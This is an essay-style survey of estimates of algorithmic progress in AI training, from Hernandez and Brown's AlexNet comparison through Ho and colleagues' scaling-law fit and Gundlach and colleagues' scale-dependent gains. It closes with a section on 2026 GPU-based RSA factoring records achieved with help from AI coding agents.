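Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices, so researchers can count fairly accurately how many operations a finished training run used. But they can't calculate in advance how many operations a network will need to reach a given level of skill. Between 2020 and 2024 two groups adapted the older methods to deal with this problem. Later work has revised their figures, which are now mainly of historical interest.

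Progress is easier to measure in factoring than in AI training for three reasons. A factorisation is either right or wrong, whereas an image classifier might label 79% or 81% of its pictures correctly, and somebody has to decide which level counts as success. RSA-240 is a fixed number, but researchers keep improving the data that networks learn from, so the problem changes along with the method. Finally, the number field sieve's running-time formula comes from theory, though its correction term is unknown, while the corresponding formulas in AI are curves fitted to earlier training runs.

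### AlexNet's accuracy as a fixed target

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI held performance fixed at the level of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time. Hernandez and Brown took 15 other networks, most of them newer, and counted the operations needed to train each one to the same accuracy.

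Training AlexNet involved 90 passes through 1.28 million images, at 0.77 billion operations per image. That product is multiplied by 3 because adjusting the network after each prediction takes about twice as much work as the prediction itself. The total is 2.7 × 10¹⁷ operations. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 6.0 × 10¹⁵, or 44 times fewer.

| Network | Year | Passes through the images | Operations per image | Saving relative to AlexNet |
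|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 billion | 1 |
| VGG-11 | 2014 | 12 | 7.98 billion | 0.7 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 billion | 4.3 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 billion | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 billion | 44 |

VGG-11 ended up more accurate than AlexNet but needed more computation to reach AlexNet's accuracy, so a more accurate network doesn't always reach an older target with less computation.

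A saving of 44 times in seven years means that the computation required halved about every 16 months. For comparison, Hernandez and Brown put the gain from hardware at 11 times. They calculated this from Moore's law, as a doubling every two years for seven years (2^3.5 ≈ 11.3), rather than measuring it. OpenAI announced that algorithms had yielded more than "classical hardware efficiency" on AI tasks with high recent investment.

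The 44-fold gain from algorithms and the 11-fold gain from hardware multiply, so training to AlexNet's level became about 480 times cheaper. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 61% of that. In the comments on *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, an essay about the result, one reader asked whether the 44 already included the hardware gain, which would leave only a factor of 4 for software. Another replied that faster chips make operations cheaper but don't reduce how many a network needs.

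### How this differs from rerunning a solver

The most similar classical study is Bixby's test of successive CPLEX releases, but there the old releases often hit the time limit. AlexNet always reaches the target because the target is its own accuracy, so there are no unfinished runs to estimate.

However, the factor of 44 excludes progress on tasks that AlexNet could not do at all. Hernandez and Brown thought that new capabilities were probably a larger part of progress than the savings they had measured. They gave the example of DQN, an early game-playing network. Scaling it up to play Go as well as AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much computation as AlphaGo used, or more. Nobody would run that experiment, so the saving is missing from the data.

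Bixby also measured seconds, while Hernandez and Brown counted operations. Their factor therefore excludes gains from faster code for graphics processors and from less precise arithmetic, both of which would shorten training time. In a public contest that measured cost in dollars, the price of training a network to a higher accuracy on ImageNet fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60. That figure combines savings from all sources, including better algorithms and cheaper cloud rental.

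As with the factoring records, the old computation may have used more compute than it needed. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes, and if training had stopped there, the measured saving would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that shrinks the newer networks' learning steps during training. This made no meaningful difference to final accuracy, but it often increased the measured saving by a factor of 2 to 4, which at the upper end is nearly as large as the whole saving from AlexNet to GoogLeNet.

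They also tried other targets. The computation needed to match ResNet-50, a more accurate classifier from 2015, halved every 17 months, close to the AlexNet result. For translation from English to French, it fell 61-fold in three years, halving every six months. So the rate seemed to depend more on the task than on the accuracy required. But Erdil and Besiroglu later found a tenfold gap between easy and hard thresholds, which is evidence against this, and they looked for a method that didn't require choosing a threshold.

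### Fitting a curve to published models

They fitted one formula, with a term for the passage of time, to many published image classifiers. The fit gave a halving time of about nine months, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 25 months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the idea to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023.

A language model predicts the next *token*, which is a word or a piece of a word. Its *loss* is low when it gives high probability to the tokens that actually follow. Researchers often report *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Ho and colleagues used scores on three standard collections of text, two of them drawn from Wikipedia.

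They started from a *scaling law*, a fitted formula for how the loss L falls as models grow:

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. Ho and colleagues left E out of their main fit because they could not estimate it precisely from their data, and including it hardly changed the result.

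To represent algorithmic progress, they let both remaining terms shrink steadily with the date. For a model published t years after a reference year, the formula becomes

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}e^{-at}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}e^{-bt}$$

The best fit has α = 0.068, a = 0.004, β = 0.040 and b = 0.036. Progress alone therefore shrinks the data term by about 3.5% a year. Getting the same reduction by adding data would take 2.5 times as much data, because the term depends on D only through D^0.040. Progress is thus equivalent to exponential growth in data at a rate of b/β, or 0.90 a year. The same calculation for parameters gives a/α, or only 0.06.

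Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so the two rates add up to 0.96 a year. This is a factor of 2.6 a year, or a doubling every 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues repeated the fit on 100 resampled versions of their data and reported a median doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

The split between parameters and data is much less certain than their sum. Neither a nor b is individually distinguishable from zero statistically, because fits with a larger a have a smaller b. The formula also cannot separate better learning methods from better training text, so the "algorithmic" gain includes improvements in data quality.

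### Effective compute

*Effective compute* is the physical computation used in training multiplied by the algorithmic factor since a reference year. Hernandez and Brown used the idea in 2020. They imagined scaling up the models of 2012, with more data and some tuning "but nothing more clever than that", until those models matched the ones from 2018. According to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the computation used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold over that period. Multiplying this by the algorithmic factor of 25 up to 2018 gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute.

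Ho and colleagues estimated that between 2014 and 2023, language models gained a factor of 22,000 from algorithms and about a million from physical computation, for a combined factor of 22 billion. On a logarithmic scale, computation accounts for 58% and algorithms for 42%. The million is a generous rounding, since the doubling every six months that they cite gives about 260,000 over nine years.

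The 22,000 figure is much less certain. It comes from the ten best-fitting versions of the formula together, which have a median doubling time of 7.8 months. The preferred version's doubling time of 8.4 months would give about 7,400 over nine years. Because a modest uncertainty in the doubling time compounds over that period, the ends of that version's 95% interval would give 190 and 17 million.

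They also compared pairs of well-known models, using a Shapley split to divide the credit for the fall in perplexity from the earlier model to the later one. Larger models and datasets get most of the credit for every pair, and algorithms get the rest. The algorithms' share ranges from 5%, between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-2 from 2019, to 41%, between a network from 2012 and one from 2016. (The transformer is the design behind nearly all later language models.) Both this split and the 58% and 42% above give computation more credit than algorithms, but the percentages needn't match, since the Shapley split divides a fall in perplexity and the earlier one divides the growth in effective compute.

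Anson Ho later reviewed the field for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. With updated data, the interval for the 2024 estimate widened to between 1.5 and 64 times a year. Newer estimates range from about 6 times a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) to between 16 and 60 in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). However, these newer estimates also include some progress made after the main stage of training.

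### Assumptions behind the fit

In the formula, a year of progress multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every model size, so on a graph of loss against computation, the curve shifts sideways without changing its slope. Ho and colleagues give a counterexample in their appendix. A 2022 rule for balancing model size against data cut the computation needed by a factor of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2, but by a factor of 4 at the scale of PaLM, a much larger model. Ho and colleagues also tried formulas in which the exponents changed over time or differed between transformers and other designs. Some of these predicted held-out models about as well as the preferred formula, so the data could not determine which was right. Their dataset also contained no direct example of a 10,000-fold saving, let alone a 22,000-fold one. Gundlach and colleagues have since argued that growth in computation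 may explain most of the measured progress.

The scores also have to be comparable across eleven years, and small changes in testing can affect them a lot. In the fit, one year of progress lowers perplexity by about 10%. Switching from whole words to pieces of words lowered it by about 30% in one older network, equivalent to more than three years of progress. Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to another model's training data cut its perplexity on Wikipedia articles by a third. Ho and colleagues expected such differences to act mostly as noise or as one-time jumps. But if a one-time drop of 30% affected every later model, it would account for almost a third of the trend measured over the eleven years.

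The fit also assumes that the older models were well tuned, because it counts better settings as algorithmic progress. The same question came up with the discrete logarithm record of 2016, but that team had published how much computation a more efficient plan would have needed. Nobody has such figures for most of the 231 language models. Even the amount of training data is open to interpretation, because some models are trained on the same text several times. The doubling time came out between 3.5 and 9.2 months, depending on how Ho and colleagues counted repeated text and handled missing records.

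The formula also assumes that every laboratory has the same algorithms in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed how this could bias the estimated rate of progress. Suppose that laboratories with better methods use less data because they need less to compete. Models trained on little data then do surprisingly well, so the fit underestimates how much data helps. This makes β too small, and the estimated rate of progress, b/β, too high. If the laboratories with the best methods also have the most data, the estimate is too low. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year could be estimated as 16.5% or 93%.

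Some evidence suggests that the fitted β of 0.040 is too small. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed give about 0.37, roughly nine times as large. If β were 0.37 and b were unchanged, a year of progress would be equivalent to only 10% more data instead of 2.5 times as much. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two values could differ for many reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the range of model sizes in their data, but Ho called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in the review for Epoch AI.

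### Chips, budgets and algorithms

The "compute" in these studies is not the hardware factor of the classical comparisons. It is the total number of operations in a training run, which rises when chips improve but also when a company buys more of them. To recover something like the classical split, one has to divide it again:

$$\text{effective compute}=\text{budget}\times\text{operations per dollar}\times\text{algorithmic factor}$$

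Three growth rates are enough for a rough example. Epoch AI estimates that spending on large training runs has grown 2.4 times a year. Its figure for the performance of AI chips per dollar, on another Epoch AI page, is an increase of about 49% a year, rounded here to a factor of 1.5. The doubling time of 8.4 months gives 2.7 times a year for algorithms. Suppose that a laboratory starts with a training budget of $1 million and follows all three trends for three years:

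| | Factor per year | Factor over three years | Share of the total | Share at a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger budget | 2.4 | 13.8 | 38% | |
| Better chips | 1.5 | 3.4 | 18% | 29% |
| Better algorithms | 2.7 | 19.7 | 44% | 71% |
| All together | 9.7 | 918 | 100% | 100% |

By the third year, the laboratory spends $13.8 million on a run and has about 920 times as much effective compute as at the start. Physical computation accounts for 56% of the gain and algorithms for 44%, but most of the growth in computation came from higher spending. With the budget held at $1 million, algorithms would account for 71% of the gain. AI could therefore have progressed mainly through computation even if algorithms improved much faster than chips.

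The three rates come from different periods and samples, so the shares are only illustrative. Budgets and chips together give growth of 3.6 times a year, while Epoch AI estimates that training computation has grown 4.4 times a year since 2010. Higher chip utilisation explains only part of the gap, since it contributed just 1.1 times a year in Epoch AI's breakdown of that growth.

The figures of Hernandez and Brown for 2012 to 2018 give spending an even larger share. If chips improved twofold every two years, they contributed a factor of 8 to the 300,000-fold growth in computation. Larger budgets and running more chips at once account for the remaining factor of about 37,500, and algorithms contributed a separate factor of 25. On a logarithmic scale, the shares are 13% for chips, 67% for budgets and parallel running, and 20% for algorithms. Some of the 67% belongs to algorithms, though, because,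 as Hernandez and Brown point out, the number of chips that can usefully work on one problem is partly a scientific question.

Estimates for AI training classify more efficient code differently from the classical studies. When Koch and colleagues timed solvers, they counted a program's more efficient use of the processor as algorithmic progress. In a count of training operations, the same improvement looks like growth in computation, because it lets a laboratory perform more operations per dollar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives an example of how this can lead to double counting. A company buys more chips, and the extra traffic between them cuts utilisation from 60% of peak speed to 40%. Its engineers then bring it back to 60%. They may well call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but if the figure for the company's growth in computation already assumes 60% utilisation,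 multiplying it by 1.5 counts the improvement twice.

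## Gains in AI training that depend on scale

Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient by 2023, but they fitted a trend to published models, which doesn't identify the algorithms responsible. Gundlach and colleagues tested well-known improvements one at a time and found that the gains were far too small to account for the estimate. They also found that the biggest change of the period, the switch to transformers, saves more compute the larger the training run. If they are right, much of what looks like steady progress from new algorithms comes from using a few old ones at ever larger scale.

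### Searching for the missing factor

Gundlach and colleagues ran their tests on a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They swapped one modern component at a time for its predecessor and measured how much more computation the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Modern component | Saving in computation |
|---|---|
| Normalising the input of each layer instead of its output | 1.87 |
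| AdamW, which sets the learning step for each parameter separately | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding, a way of representing word order | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a mathematical function used inside each layer | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for shrinking the learning steps | Under 1.05 |

Separate savings like these often don't multiply. If these had, replacing four modern components with older ones at once would have raised the computation needed 3.55 times, but it raised it only 1.33 times. The older parts evidently suit one another, much as a Model T engine might well run better in a Model T than in a modern car. Replacing one part at a time therefore makes each modern part look more valuable than it was.

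The largest change was the move away from the LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. Even including that change, the combined saving was only 7.9-fold.

Some improvements are hard to test on small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took figures for them from other papers. By their reading, a *mixture of experts*, which uses only part of the network for each token, reduces training compute by at most a factor of 2. Splitting text into tokens poorly can increase training compute by 68%, although *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that this figure seems to come from applying an English-only scheme to text in many languages. The combined gain from all the improvements was less than a factor of 100, which leaves a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

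### Loss curves with different slopes

Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs of various sizes on the same web text. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million, tiny by current standards. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors. For each design, the team fitted a curve relating the lowest loss reached to C, the number of training operations, after subtracting 1.9 from the loss for the part that no model can remove.

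| Design | Loss above 1.9 |
|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 86.2 × C^−0.093 |
| Transformer with 2017-style components | 74.9 × C^−0.089 |
| LSTM | 39.7 × C^−0.067 |

The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the modern components reduce the computation needed by roughly the same factor at any scale. The LSTM's exponent is clearly smaller, so its loss falls more slowly as computation grows.

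To see what a difference in exponents does, write the old method's loss as E + aC^−p and the new method's as E + bC^−q, with q larger than p. The two methods reach the same loss when

$$a\,C_{\text{old}}^{-p}=b\,C_{\text{new}}^{-q}\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C_{\text{new}}}=\left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/p}C_{\text{new}}^{(q-p)/p}$$

If p and q were equal, the power of C on the right would disappear and the new method would save a constant factor, which is the sideways shift that Ho and colleagues assumed. When the exponents differ, the saving grows as a power of the computation used, much as the advantage of an n² algorithm over an n³ one grows with the size of the problem. For LSTMs and modern transformers, that power is (0.093 − 0.067) / 0.067, or 0.39, so each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4.

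| Operations for the transformer | Loss | Operations for an LSTM with the same loss | Transformer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 5.4 | 6.2 × 10¹⁵ | 6 |
| 10¹⁷ | 4.2 | 3.7 × 10¹⁸ | 37 |
| 10¹⁹ | 3.4 | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 220 |
| 10²¹ | 2.9 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,300 |
| 10²³ | 2.5 | 7.9 × 10²⁶ | 7,900 |

Now suppose that a laboratory trains the same transformer design every year and only raises the budget. Gundlach and colleagues use a growth rate of 4.2 times a year for training computation. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM then grows by 4.2^0.39, or about 1.75 times a year. An analyst who measures progress against LSTMs would report that algorithms were improving by 75% a year, although nobody had changed the algorithm at all. (Gundlach and colleagues put this rate at about 63%.)

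They found one other gain that depends on scale, the 2022 rule for balancing model size against data. The older rule put most of any extra computation into larger models, while the newer one increases model size and data about equally. According to the paper's formula, the newer rule reduces the computation needed by a factor of only 1.2 at 10²⁰ operations but about 7 at 10²³. Steve Byrnes, who wrote *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks this is partly why the mistake in the older rule lasted for years. It wasted little computation until training runs became huge, and finding it took a series of expensive runs.

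In the current version of the paper, these factors multiply to a gain of about 3,360 by 2023. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352, the new balancing rule 3.7, and everything else 2.6. The first two factors, which depend on scale, make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. An earlier version gave a total of 6,930, and that figure remains in the abstract that Gundlach and colleagues published for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The revised total is smaller by a factor of 6.5 than the gain of 22,000 they set out to explain.

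### How the baseline sets the rate

The same models can show fast progress or none, depending on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each larger than the last. The series gains efficiency every year relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer of the same date stays at a factor of 2, so the rate of progress by that measure is zero.

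Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) makes a related comparison using figures from the earlier version of the paper. Efficiency improved about 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 along the historical path, where compute budgets rose every year. The same algorithms give only a 155-fold gain when computation is held at 10¹⁸ operations. The efficiency gain doubles every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. In the terms of a crossed experiment, the interaction between algorithm and scale is the ratio of the two gains, about 138.

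Nearly all of the gain behind the 13-month doubling time comes from replacing LSTMs with transformers, which a laboratory can do only once. The 155-fold gain is also specific to 10¹⁸ operations, and would be larger or smaller at a different fixed level of computation.

One reader of Byrnes's essay objected that the fit by Ho and colleagues should avoid this error. Their data include models of many sizes from many years, so if later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same computation, the fit should show no progress. This is right in principle, but as the same reader conceded, date and computation rise together so closely in the data that their effects are hard to separate.

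Comparing algorithms over a short interval removes most of the inflation caused by scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the newer model, so the measured gain is 3.3. With only 10²⁵ operations, the 2026 algorithms would produce a model that the 2025 algorithms could match with 2.5 × 10²⁵, so the gain at constant computation is 2.5. Scale therefore inflates the measured gain by a factor of 1.3, instead of 138.

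Davidson's method resembles the way Bixby multiplied the speedups between successive CPLEX releases. A company that updates the baseline every few months counts the growing advantage of a new method only until the next update. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress this way, and wants them to publish the results.

### Extending curves from small experiments

Most of the claimed gain lies far outside the range of the experiments. In a review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho calls it a heroic extrapolation over five orders of magnitude and notes that the dependence on scale might change with scale. Ho says the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ operations, so only the first row of the table above compares the two designs at a scale where the team tested both.

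The LSTM curve requires even more extrapolation than the transformer curve. Calculating a 7,900-fold advantage for a transformer trained with 10²³ operations requires knowing how well an LSTM would perform with nearly 10²⁷, ten orders of magnitude more than the largest LSTM in the study used. Nobody will ever train such an LSTM, so the baseline is as hypothetical as Gaussian elimination on a 1947 computer.

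Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total depends on the exponents. When they kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed and made the gap between the exponents 25% smaller or larger, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, compared with the original estimate of 3,360. When they changed the gap without fixing any measured point, it ranged from 17 to more than 2 million, but that test is too harsh because the altered curves no longer fit the experiments. Statistical error in the fits is small, at most 0.001 in an exponent. The greater risk is that better settings would change the curve.

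The LSTMs are more likely to have had bad settings, because hardly anyone has studied how to scale them up. When Gundlach and colleagues switched off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of the network during training, the loss of one LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9. Adding a second layer made results worse. They admit that a "golden" set of parameters could still narrow the gap. As a precedent, they note that researchers long thought plain gradient descent was inherently bad for training transformers, until someone found settings that brought it close to the newer method.

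Other errors would make the paper's estimate of the gain too small. The paper treats the saving from a mixture of experts as a constant factor of 2, but Forethought cites two studies that found larger savings, 7-fold at 10²² operations and 20-fold at 10²⁰. In both studies, the saving grew with computation. Because the two figures disagree badly, they are better evidence that the saving depends on scale than of its size. The paper's trend for computation also follows notable models in general and reaches only about 2 × 10²³ operations in 2025, far fewer than the largest runs used.

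I trust the direction of the result more than any of its totals. The difference in slope is visible in the experiments, and an earlier study of speech models also found that transformers scale better than LSTMs. But these experiments can't determine whether the factor at the frontier is 500 or 30,000.

### Better data as the missing factor

Ho thinks that scale explains only part of the rapid progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, Ho's best guess for the current rate, the later model should be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs don't look that different. Ho attributes much of the progress to training data, drawing on an argument by Beren Millidge. Laboratories used to train on raw web pages. They now filter their text heavily, pay experts to write examples, and have models generate text for other models to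 learn from.

*Distillation*, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, shows how large such gains can be. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities and needed 3% of the computation, a reduction of more than thirtyfold. That figure leaves out the computation used to train the teacher, which anyone who doesn't already have the large model would also need.

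Byrnes agrees that data matter a lot but argues that they can't explain the estimate of 22,000, because it was based on perplexity on fixed collections of text, which better training data improve only slightly. I'm not sure the effect is always so slight, since better training data cut the Wikipedia perplexity of the model mentioned earlier by a third. Still, data better explain progress on benchmarks, because companies can collect examples of the skills that the tests measure.

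In Byrnes's account, learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since the transformer arrived, or about 30% a year. Better use of particular chips brings further savings but has a ceiling, since nobody can use more than 100% of a processor. The rest comes from data and from changes that efficiency doesn't describe well, such as training models to reason at length before answering. He checks this against nanochat, a program that in 2026 could train a model as capable as GPT-2 for $73. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, some 600 times as much. Byrnes suggests this split:

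| Source of the saving | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Code fitted to the hardware | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better data | 8 | 33% |

Only the total comes from actual prices. Byrnes chose the factors to show that his account could produce that total, so they aren't independent evidence for the account. But GPT-2's level is a useful target because it has been fixed since 2019, and progress towards it excludes the extra benefit that modern methods give at larger scale.

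Some commenters thought Byrnes had given algorithms too little credit. One listed 15 techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including an optimiser called Muon that alone may halve the computation needed. A member of the paper's team replied that these techniques came after the period the paper covers. The commenter also pointed to Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model that needed about a tenth of the computation of two open models from 2023 to reach the same score on a test of common sense. Byrnes answered that Gopher had trained on roughly twenty times as many books. Neither side could settle the disagreement, because the models differed in both data and method and nobody had compared the methods on the same data.

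*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, November 2026) suggests how much a measure based on loss can miss. Among open weight models with the same perplexity before their final stages of training, scores on a combined index of benchmarks rose about half as fast as at the frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Nothing that shows up in the loss curves of Gundlach and colleagues can account for this rise. Scale may therefore explain a good deal of the older gains in perplexity, while data and later training may explain more of the recent gains on benchmarks.

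### Estimates and statements since 2025

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The baseline is the computation that earlier models used to reach the same capability. Capability is measured from many benchmarks together instead of from the loss on one text. Epoch AI's summary of the research gives 95% intervals that run from 2 to 50 times a year, depending on the family of models. Two other calculations in the paper gave 10 and 20 times.

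A 3,360-fold gain over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023 is about 2.1 times a year. This is compatible with the faster rate, which covers a more recent period, includes some progress from the later stages of training, and counts better training data, most of which Gundlach and colleagues left out. The faster rate also doesn't measure what the gain would have been at constant computation, because the models it is based on became larger as the methods improved.

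Estimates like this depend on how much computation each model used, which companies rarely publish. Anthropic gave partial information in December 2026, when Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that most of the company's 2026 models had used less than 10²⁶ operations. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the computation used. If they overestimated it by a factor of three for a new model but had the older models right, their estimate of algorithmic progress is too low by the same factor.

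Kaplan's baseline is Anthropic's earlier models. The company gave an upper limit on computation rather than a figure for each run, so outsiders cannot calculate the algorithmic factor. In the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov observed that the word "most" in the statement means the largest models could have exceeded 10²⁶. The limit includes the later stages of training but not the experiments behind a final run, and Kaplan still called computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) contains an outsider's guess in the same direction, that algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of overall progress.

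In October 2026, Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind had credited more computation and organisational investment for one of its models, Gemini 4 Argon, scoring above the trend on the company's internal index of capabilities. This is compatible with Kaplan's explanation of the growth as a whole, because DeepMind was explaining only the gain above a trend that already includes the usual yearly progress in algorithms. Algorithms could have produced most of the trend at both companies while extra computation produced the jump above it at one of them.

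### If training runs stop growing

Forecasters care about this because chips, electricity or money may limit the size of training runs long before researchers run out of ideas. On Gundlach and colleagues' account, measured algorithmic progress would then slow too. With the exponents above, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by 75% a year while computation grows 4.2-fold. If computation grew only 1.5-fold a year, the advantage would grow by 17%. At constant computation the advantage would stop growing, and further gains would have to come from new algorithms or better data.

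This affects proposals to cap training runs by international agreement. Forethought mentions one that sets a limit of 10²⁴ operations and assumes that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. After five years, a run at the limit would then achieve what took 243 times as much computation at the start. At the rate of the 155-fold gain, the factor would be only about 23, and even that includes the switch to transformers. A cap would therefore remain effective for longer than its designers expected.

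Forethought adds the counterargument that if new algorithms become worthwhile only at larger scales, past progress is weak evidence of what researchers might find with runs much larger than today's. If the world scaled up computation a great deal and then stopped, many methods might still be unexplored. The same reasoning implies that algorithmic progress is harder to hold back while computation keeps growing, because a method with a large enough advantage is obvious even when implemented badly.

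Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, gives a reason to expect less of a slowdown. He estimated how much computation it took to develop 36 innovations used in two leading models, and concluded that caps on computation alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But his estimates cover the computation needed to discover an improvement, not the savings from using it, which Gundlach and colleagues studied. A laboratory with eight processors might invent something as important as the transformer and still see only a sixfold saving from it.

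DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 with limited access to chips. The final training run took 2.8 million processor-hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1. However, according to Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the innovations that helped most were ones that work best at scale. DeepSeek therefore had to use a lot of computation to achieve these savings.

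If better data are the main source of progress, improvement could continue for as long as laboratories can find or generate better examples, even if training runs stay the same size. This may not always hold, since Forethought cites a paper which claims that filtering the data helps small runs but loses its advantage in large ones. Byrnes's account implies that learning algorithms improve slowly and that better code can add only a limited amount, with data and new kinds of training accounting for the remaining gains.

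McCandlish expects progress might even speed up without much larger training runs, as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms. Economic models of this feedback loop depend on how much a given increase in research effort raises efficiency. Progress accelerates by itself if efficiency more than doubles each time total research effort doubles, and fades below that threshold. Epoch AI reports that estimates fall on both sides of this threshold. Davidson thinks that correcting the estimates for scale makes little difference, but in his hypothetical example the correction lowers the growth rate of efficiency by about a quarter, which would turn an estimate 20% above the threshold into one about 9% below it.

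## Factoring on graphics processors, from RSA-260 to RSA-896

In September 2026, after more than six years without a new factoring record, employees of two AI companies set records 16 days apart using the kind of chips that laboratories buy to train language models. Both moved the number field sieve from ordinary processors to these graphics processors (GPUs), and AI agents helped with the software. Comparison with an extrapolated baseline shows a very large saving in machine time, but it can't separate the effect of hardware from that of algorithms, because the chip and the program changed together.

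### Three numbers in three months

| Number | Bits | Date | Factored by | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 | February 2020 | Boudot and colleagues | 2,700 core-years |
| RSA-260 | 862 | 3 September 2026 | Eric Lu, Cognition | 13.5 GPU-years |
| RSA-896 | 896 | 19 September 2026 | Stephen Weis, Anthropic | About 30 GPU-years |
| RSA-270 | 895 | November 2026 | Eric Lu, Cognition | None |

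Lu announced the factoring of RSA-260 on social media, and Cook (2026) published both factors the same day in *New RSA number factored*. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two factors of RSA-896 and credits the work to Weis and Claude, Anthropic's language model. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks attacks on RSA, gives the total GPU time and reports that the computation ran for ten days on up to 2,048 GPUs. Running continuously, that many GPUs would have provided 56 GPU-years in ten days, so that total implies that only about 1,100 were busy on average. This fits *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026), which describes a run on idle GPUs.

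The same website attributes RSA-270 to Lu. RSA-270 and RSA-896 both have 270 decimal digits, but RSA-270 is one bit shorter, so it didn't break the record. It is about 3% easier to factor, according to the NFS formula. If Lu publishes the computing time, it could be compared with Weis's 30 GPU-years with almost no adjustment for size, which is rare among factoring records.

Brent's straight line through the older records had put a 260-digit factorisation in early 2013 and a 270-digit one in early 2014.

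### What the AI agents did

The first reports on how RSA-260 was factored were confused. Lu said at first that the method was "good old paper and pencil". Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reported that Lu had seemingly used no AI, although Cognition's own coding agent, Devin, had given conflicting answers. The article's guess was that Lu had tried random primes until one divided the number, and another Cognition engineer described at least seven months of testing primes "by hand". Neither account can be right, because there are about 10¹²⁷ primes with 130 digits, far too many to try.

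Lu published a technical account on 9 September. According to kjfriedo's summary, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, Lu used the ordinary number field sieve and a heavily optimised version of CADO-NFS, the program behind the previous two records. Devin agents helped write and optimise the GPU code, tune the parameters and organise the runs. Lu's account is the one to believe because it is first-hand and gives the sizes and running times of each stage.

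Claude's part in RSA-896 was similar. Eisele (2026) writes in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs. If the ten days cover only the computation, the run began around the day Lu's account appeared, so Weis probably had a working program before reading that account.

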